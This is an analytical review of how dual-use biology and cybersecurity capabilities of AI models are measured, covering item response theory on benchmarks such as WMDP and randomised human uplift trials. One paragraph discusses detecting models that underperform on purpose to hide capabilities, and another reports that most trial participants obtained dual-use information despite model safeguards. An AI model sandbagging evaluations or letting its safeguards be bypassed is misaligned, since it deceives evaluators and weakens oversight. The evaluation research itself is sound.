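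A suite can therefore include many tasks but provide little information about a system's ability on most of them. Suppose a suite has ten items for each of the ten tasks in an inventory, and every item has a discrimination of a = 1.5. If the items for eight tasks have difficulties four units below the system's ability and the other 20 items match it, coverage is 100%, but those 20 items supply 96% of the information.

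An item's information describes how well it locates a system on the scale, not how much the task matters. An item that every system passes is still evidence that they can all do the task. A developer that only needs to know whether its model can manage a basic step doesn't need a harder item, though the easy one won't measure any further progress.

Discrimination has a large effect because the formula squares it. A matched item with a = 0.5 carries a ninth as much information as one with a = 1.5. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an item with a discrimination of about 2.45, which would carry 1.5 units of information at its peak, nearly three times as much as the item in the table.

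The two-parameter model also gives a weak enough system almost no chance of success, which is wrong for multiple-choice items because the system can guess. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for this. If that minimum is 25%, the information from the matched item in the table falls from 0.56 to 0.34.

### Which biology items still separate models

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They combined IRT with an interpretive taxonomy for classifying the tasks. IRT can identify the items that are hard and separate models well, but it cannot show what those items have in common or why they are a concern.

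Ellison and colleagues found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, but tasks at the frontier still separate the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory matter for real-world risk.

This finding was partly inevitable, because models that already answer the easy questions correctly can only improve on the hard ones. The more worrying part is that the hard tasks where models are improving are also the ones that seem relevant to risk, although that relevance is theoretical. RAND's summary gives neither the number of items and models nor the categories in the taxonomy, so it does not show how many informative tasks remain or which steps of a harm pathway they belong to.

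*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 29 AI models' answers to the 1,273 dual-use biology questions in WMDP. Most questions had low discrimination, while a few separated the models sharply. Discrimination varied more, relative to its average, than in any of the five other benchmarks studied.

They then tried adaptive testing, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) had applied to general benchmarks. A program starts with a rough estimate of a model's ability, asks the most informative question for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. After 78 questions, or 6% of the set, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from all 1,273. But 78 questions picked at random reached 0.86, so the set is evidently very redundant, and careful selection added only a little.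 Each comparison involved just ten models, though the researchers averaged over many comparisons.

A test can rank models consistently without measuring dangerous knowledge. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American AI research institute Ai2, extends IRT to estimate several abilities at once. The researchers applied it to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, including WMDP. They did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and the analysis identified two main abilities, general reasoning and safety.

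WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Ai2 counted failing or refusing to give the dangerous knowledge as the desired response, so the negative sign means that models with stronger general reasoning tended to answer more questions correctly. The correlation with safety was 0.21 and not statistically significant.

Squaring 0.89 gives about 0.79, so general reasoning accounts for roughly 79% of the variation in scores. The remaining 21% includes random error and any knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that does not vary with general reasoning. Evaluators of dual-use tasks are mainly interested in that knowledge, but a total score cannot separate it from random error. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier. The abilities the analysis identifies also depend on which benchmarks it includes.

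### Eight safety benchmarks and three abilities

Researchers have also used IRT to study how models behave rather than what they can do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. The items test whether a model complies with harmful requests, refuses harmless ones or answers truthfully. The results cannot show what a model could help someone do, but evaluators could use the same method to check whether the tests in a dual-use suite measure different things.

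The researchers dropped 188 items that had either no usable answers or the same result for every model, then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of abilities that would account for the eight estimates. One ability explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Ability | Benchmarks | Items |
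|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 2,728 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 1,619 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 720 |

OR-Bench-Hard is reversed because it rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the other three benchmarks in the group and zero on this one. The model would be useless, but its unweighted average for the group would be 75%, because the other three benchmarks measure much the same behaviour.

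A benchmark's description was a poor guide to its group. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither grouped with the refusal benchmarks. Scoring may partly explain this. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight scored by searching answers for matching text, so what the researchers call contextual harm could partly reflect the scoring method. They caution that the names only summarise statistical patterns, and that their data do not clearly show whether there are two abilities or three.

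A dual-use suite could have the same problem. If it contains three tests of laboratory troubleshooting and one of DNA design, a simple average gives troubleshooting three-quarters of the weight. A reader could notice this from the tests' names, but would need the models' answers to find out whether the three troubleshooting tests measure the same thing.

Subject labels can also make a suite look more varied than it is. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses part of Humanity's Last Exam, where the engineering questions had a median difficulty of 1.65, compared with about 0.10 for computer science and for the humanities. According to the paper, all the subjects could reflect one reasoning ability despite these differences, if the models that do well in one subject also do well in the others.

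### What correlated items mean for coverage

Results on most items rise together because more capable models do better at nearly everything. IRT accounts for this with the ability parameter, θ. But items can remain correlated even among systems of equal ability if they share something else, such as a source document or an unusual piece of knowledge. Standard IRT assumes there is no such leftover correlation, so when there is, the test looks more precise than it is.

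A simple approximation shows the size of the effect. When n items all have the same leftover correlation r with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent items. Ten items with r = 0.5 are worth about 1.8. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench asks three questions about each of 52 protocols, and a model that happens to know a protocol well may have an advantage on all three. If r were 0.5 within each protocol and zero between protocols, the 156 questions would be worth 78 independent ones. The 0.5 is invented, but an evaluator with the item-level answers could estimate the real figure.

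As n grows, the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/r, so more items of the same kind eventually add almost nothing. The ceiling is hard to estimate in practice. *Enough is enough*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses data from 200 items and 70 models. A first calculation gave a ceiling of about 26 items, and correcting for statistical bias raised it to about 518, which still did not fit the post's other results.

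When results on test items are correlated, a long list of items may contain much less evidence than its length suggests. Correlation also means that if results on two tasks have always risen together, a test of one provides some evidence about the other, even though the untested task counts as zero in the coverage formula.

The strength of that evidence depends on which models produced the correlation. Almost any two tests of knowledge will correlate highly across a group that ranges from very weak to very strong models. Ai2's figure of 0.89 for WMDP comes from 100 models. If the leading models differed only a third as much in general reasoning as that group did, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation among them would be about 0.55. Two tests that correlate strongly across all models can therefore still give different results for the few being considered for release.

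The same caution applies to combined scores. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the BCI, an index that combines several biosecurity benchmarks into one number. The index rises clearly across generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse risky tasks. A single number makes a trend easy to follow, but it cannot show whether a low value reflects refusals, weak general ability or one missing skill.

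### Measuring ability after saturation

Developers usually respond to saturation by writing harder items, which is expensive in biology and cybersecurity because experts have to write and check them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), published in October by researchers from LASR Labs, UK AISI and other organisations, tests whether the old items are still useful. The full transcript of a model's work shows how it solved an item, while the score records only whether it did.

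The researchers recreated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they treated an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They used IRT on the remaining, harder items to measure the new models' ability. Then they tried to predict that ability from transcripts of saturated items that the new models had solved. Since every answer in these transcripts was correct, the predictions had to rely on how the models had reached their answers.

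The best method had an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26 (a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability), compared with 1.37 (about 1.2 units) for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones, ignoring the general tendency of models to improve.

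The method worked well in cybersecurity, where the error was 0.26 against a baseline of 1.39. Hiding the models' tool use raised the cybersecurity error from 0.20 to 0.79, and hiding their written reasoning raised it to 0.75. Developers of closed models often withhold that reasoning. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for six closed models without it, but the researchers tested this only on coding. In science and mathematics, the improvement over the baseline was not statistically significant, and the study included no dual-use biology benchmark.

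The method performed worst on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. On an item with a = 1.5 where the judges' estimate would give a model a 50% chance of success, the model's real chance would be at least 95%. An evaluator using the method for safety would have missed a jump in ability when noticing it mattered most, so transcripts are better used to supplement harder tests than to replace them.

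### Whether to remove redundant items

The argument for pruning a suite is mostly that it lowers the cost of testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items could closely reproduce the full rankings on several benchmarks, a saving of 97–99%. A developer could run a test that short on every intermediate version of a model. Spagliardi and colleagues add that the savings could go toward broader coverage. This is a strong argument for pruning a dual-use suite, because an evaluator would probably learn much more from a few agent tests of neglected tasks than from a thousand similar quiz questions.

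By these studies' standards, a short test succeeds if it reproduces the full test's results for the available models. Testing for a skill that few or none of those models have contributes almost nothing to that goal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded items that had the same result for every model, which makes sense when comparing those models. In a dual-use suite, however, an item that every model fails may test the bottleneck in a harm pathway, and the first success on it would be the result evaluators are looking for.

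Low discrimination can also have more than one cause. An item may fail to separate strong models from weak ones because its answer key is wrong, or because it tests a specialised skill that does not follow general ability. Such a skill may depend, for instance, on whether a developer trained its model on a certain kind of laboratory data. The two cases can look the same in a table of right and wrong answers, so someone who knows the subject has to read the item to tell them apart. A textbook by Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that no purely statistical procedure can establish whether a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure.

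The estimates are often unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks typically have far fewer models than human exams have test-takers, and far more items. AI models' abilities may also fall into clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this unreliability when they divided their models into two halves. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that discourages extreme values raised this to 68%. Their study had far more models than the 29 in the WMDP analysis.

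Discrimination can also change with an item's wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of the same questions. On a set of mathematics problems, items that separated models well in one language were hardly more likely than others to do so in another (average correlation about 0.10). The paper concludes that discrimination depends on how an item is phrased in each language. Some of the disagreement could also be the kind of estimation error that the split-half comparison revealed.

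Items that are too easy to rank models can still reveal odd patterns of answers. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones may be underperforming on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be unusually cautious on part of a refusal benchmark, and a statistic based on such patterns flagged about 90% of the affected runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When the models were cautious throughout, it flagged only 35%, because their answers resembled those of a model with a different but ordinary level of strictness. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those cases. The experiment tested refusals in models that were following instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about models that hide dangerous knowledge, but it shows why an evaluator might keep some items that seem redundant.

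An evaluator who keeps every item can still miss an important change by looking only at the total. Suppose three of a suite's 100 items test a bottleneck skill, and a new model passes all three after its predecessor failed them. If nothing else changes, the total rises from 60% to 63%. The standard error of a 60% score on 100 independent items is about 5 points, so a reader could reasonably dismiss the change as noise. If the evaluator reported the three items separately, it would be much harder to dismiss three passes out of three on a skill that no earlier model had shown.

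Evaluators can avoid some of this by pruning items within tasks but not across them, so that every bottleneck keeps its own items and score. Spagliardi and colleagues did something similar with difficulty, requiring a fixed selection of questions to include equal numbers from four difficulty levels instead of simply taking the most informative ones. On the WMDP biology questions, this requirement barely changed the correlation with the full ranking, which was 0.87 with it and 0.85 without it for 78 questions, and 0.91 and 0.92 for 234 questions. To set quotas by task, evaluators would need an inventory that defines the tasks, and experts to decide which tasks should keep their items even when those items don't improve the ranking.

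## Experiments that compare test scores with what people can do

Statistical studies can show which test items distinguish one AI model from another, but a person using a model may do much better or worse than its score suggests. Researchers measure how much AI helps people directly with uplift trials. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many reach a goal set in advance, called the endpoint.

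Researchers assign participants to groups at random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than those who do not. The group without AI, called the control group, can still search the internet, since an attacker could do that without AI. Researchers also fix the endpoint, the outcome they will measure, beforehand so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards.

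Uplift can be absolute or relative. If 2% of the control group and 6% of the AI group complete a task, the absolute uplift is 4 percentage points and the relative uplift is 3 times. If the figures are 50% and 75%, the absolute uplift rises to 25 points but the relative uplift falls to 1.5 times. Relative uplift can't exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate, so when half the control group succeeds, AI can at most double the rate.

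### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

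The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core of a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether participants completed all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included some they did not need.

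Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not. Couriers collected the samples under code names, without separating them by group. The researchers registered the trial before it began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the threshold for success in virus production by a factor of five after the laboratory work ended, but before they learned the group assignments.

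Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended almost every session, but that is weaker evidence because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks. For 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with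 AI than without it.

Hong and colleagues chose the AI models partly for their scores on benchmarks about planning DNA assembly, but the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

### What low completion rates do to a trial

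A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group for 90% power is roughly

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

At the expected rates, a statistical test that looks only for a benefit, with a 5% risk of a false positive, would need about 72 people per group, close to the researchers' figure of 75. But with a control rate of 6.6%, the same test would need almost 350 people per group to detect a doubling to 13.2%.

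The researchers calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss a real effect of that size almost two times in three. Doubling the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) would raise the success rate here from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The result would also have reversed if three more members of the AI group had finished. The group's success rate would have been 9.1%, and the ratio would have been 1.4 instead of 0.8.

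Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis is weaker evidence than a result on the registered endpoint, because the researchers designed it after the trial.

Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had also expected higher completion rates, predicting on average 12% without AI and 27% with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and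 one another's forecasts, so the results may not be the only cause.

Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect matters. A fivefold uplift would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 33%, and roughly 50 people per group would be enough to detect that with 95% power. The results make such a large effect very unlikely for these models and tasks, but they do not rule out a smaller one, such as a doubling, which could matter if many people attempted the work.

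### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices doing biology tasks on a computer. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through questions from six benchmarks over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either from ABC-Bench or from a set of virology problems.

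The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to use either AI or the internet. The other ten participants alternated between the two, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without AI. Alternating removes differences in ability between groups, but the results on six of the eight benchmarks still depend on the habits of only ten people.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a relative uplift of about 3.5 times and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The table shows four of the tests.

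| Test | Time limit | Internet only | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 times | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 times | 30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 times | 61.1 points |
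| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 times | −4.8 points |

VCT has the highest relative uplift, but the absolute uplift on the DNA task is nearly three times VCT's. The last test is the only one of the eight on which AI did not help. All its participants received the published paper behind the task, so the control group already had the most important source. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions from the version they gave people, and the models sometimes refused.

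Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert results, including VCT. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on VCT.

AI models working alone often beat novices using AI. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early because a few participants found some of its questions online.

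The novices could not reliably tell when they were right. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. In a real project, someone that overconfident could waste weeks on a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This figure counts people who showed no sign of difficulty in their written comments, so it could include some who were never refused.

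### Why the results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory with evidence about AI and biosecurity. The trials differ in several ways that affect their results.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Physical work with harmless materials | Questions, programming and written problems |
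| Endpoint | One person completes all three core tasks | Accuracy on each task |
| Time | Eight weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off | Largely the same models, with safeguards |
| Support | Four hours of AI training, a stocked laboratory, no instructions | A tool for using several models, and a key paper for one test |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | About 17% with AI, 5% without |

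The choice of AI models accounts for little of the difference, because both groups of researchers used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tasks and the outcomes measured probably matter more. A novice at a computer can get full credit by copying a correct answer from a model without understanding it, but in the laboratory they have to follow the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and try again.

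Participants' skill at using AI may have mattered too. Some people in the computer trial had experience testing or prompting AI models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a picture might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. People who were struggling may have asked the AI for more help, which could hide a benefit from using it.

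The gap between the laboratory and computer trials depends partly on which measure of uplift researchers choose. Since 55.3% of the laboratory control group succeeded at growing cells, relative uplift on that task could not exceed 1.8 times. In absolute terms, AI was associated with a gain of 13.5 points on that task, slightly more than the 12-point average in the computer trial, although the laboratory figure is much less certain.

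### Other trials

Most earlier trials asked people to write plans or answer questions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) collected nine public evaluations in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. The table adds the two trials above and gives relative uplift where available.

| Trial | Task | People | Relative uplift | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planning a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
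| OpenAI, 2024 | Research for creating a biological threat | 100 | 1.15 | No |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Planning a chemical or biological attack | Not given | Not given | No |
| Meta, Llama 3 | A cybersecurity challenge | 62 | Not given | No |
| Anthropic | Answering CBRN questions | 30 | Not given | No |
| Anthropic | Acquiring an infectious virus | 24 | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Not given | 2.1 | Yes |
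| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Not given | Opus 4: 2.5; Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 | Only for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstructing a virus | Not given | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer tasks | 57 | About 3.5 | Yes |

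RAND's red-team study is now mainly of historical interest because its teams planned attacks using models much weaker than today's. Plans made with AI were slightly less viable than those made without it, but with four to six teams in each condition, only a very large difference would have been detectable. OpenAI's trial from the same period had 50 experts and 50 students, with 25 people in each condition. Experts gained an average of 0.88 points in accuracy on a ten-point scale and students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

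Anthropic measured a relative uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one trial of acquisition planning and 1.5 in another. The model was the same, so the difference must come from chance, the participants or the way Anthropic ran the trials. Comparing a new model's 2.5 with an older model's 2.1 therefore means little unless both figures come from the same trial.

Few trials have used 2026 models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having PhD-level biologists write plans. Plans written with AI scored 0.64, 1.7 times the 0.37 scored with only the internet, but no plan was fully viable. The Beam trial, described earlier, also tested planning and compared two 2026 models with each other.

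As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. VCT scores have kept rising since early 2025, when o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer sequence analysis errors, which were one of the main problems in their DNA task. Their result may therefore understate what novices could do now.

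### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A common view is that it remains a major barrier to biological weapons, because even an attacker with perfect instructions would need practice or an experienced teacher. If so, written tests overstate the danger because they measure only a model's written answers.

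Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume. They studied cases including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through complex chemical syntheses, and past efforts to document how to produce dangerous viruses. From these cases they identified what makes a technical project succeed, and concluded that language models can put those elements into words.

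The researchers then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They believe that models could already guide a motivated person and that inadequate benchmarks create a false sense of security. They want new benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through each element a project needs to succeed. This is close to asking for better coverage, with those elements as the list of what to cover.

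Brent and McKelvey have shown that one determined person can learn difficult chemistry, but not how often such people succeed, and those who fail attract less attention. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models are evidence about the quality of the advice, but a novice may be unable to follow good advice.

In the laboratory trial, more than half the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. Specialists had expected this to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, so the result favours Brent and McKelvey. Their opponents could reply that growing cells is a poor example and that other techniques take longer to learn.

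The results on measuring liquids support the opponents' view. So many participants failed at first that the researchers introduced an easier standard on the second day to let them move on. Instructions for using the equipment are easy to find, which suggests that the participants lacked practice.

The two groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and both sides can explain this. Some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, as believers in tacit knowledge would expect. Their critics can point out that anyone can watch a video, so a skill that people can learn this way is not much of a barrier.

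Neither position explains the trouble with DNA assembly well. Wrong sequences are a failure of information, so a lack of physical skill cannot explain them, and they also count against the claim that models reliably give accurate guidance. Both sides can explain the low overall completion rate, one by pointing to the difficulty of the work and the other by arguing that paid volunteers with eight weeks are less persistent than a committed attacker.

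Repeating the trial with 2026 models would better test whether information or physical skill is the main barrier. More accurate models should raise completion rates substantially if the main barrier is information. If it is physical skill, they should help with choosing materials and designing DNA but much less with bench work. In either case, automation could reduce the need for physical skill, since a robot did the handling in ABC-Bench's successful laboratory check.

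### Making uplift a standard measure

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that developers measure harmful capability uplift routinely and report it alongside benchmark scores. Their main measure is

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

They recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI to see whether people add anything to the model or merely pass on its answers. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. In the computer trial, this ratio is about 1.0 for the questions on human pathogens but only 0.5 for those on molecular biology techniques, where the novices would have done better to submit the model's answers.

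They also want trials to have at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. To claim safety, researchers would have to show that any uplift is smaller than a limit they had set in advance, and a statistically insignificant result would not be enough. Meta's brief reports of no significant effect would not meet this standard.

U is hard to interpret when the control group's success rate is very low or fairly high. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. But it can easily happen by chance. Suppose each group has 20 people and everyone has a 5% chance of success, so AI makes no difference. There is a 23% chance that nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it:

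0.95²⁰ × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.23

Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. If more than 20% of people succeed without AI, an uplift that large is impossible, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. Anthropic's fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4 can also be impossible to reach. Reporting absolute uplift as well would avoid this problem.

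### Ethical limits and cost

No ethical trial could ask people to make a real weapon. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so participants never combined them into a complete project. They also provided the laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. An ethics board approved the trial, and an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts authorised publication.

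Every such trial therefore relies on proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on similar tasks. This check requires results for both tasks, which cannot exist for the most dangerous tasks. Researchers would have to validate the method on safer pairs and assume that it also works for the dangerous ones.

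The proposed standard for a good proxy is also inconsistent. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues want proxies to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. In the appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. They present the appendix as an example that still needs testing.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimates that the VCT benchmark cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, although many benchmarks become saturated within months. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR's account is first-hand but not independent, because its writer helped run the trial and encourages people to join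 the organisation behind it.

The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 700 people needed to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost about $8.7 million. The total might be lower because some costs are fixed, but the larger trial would also need far more laboratory space. Trials with experts would be even harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

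Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would also use past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Their collection of earlier evaluations contains only nine uplift ratios, far too few for a reliable prediction, and these come from trials with different tasks and participants.

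METR's schedule also relies on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. A developer can do this with a closed model, although people could misuse the model in the meantime. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, so it would need the trial results before release.
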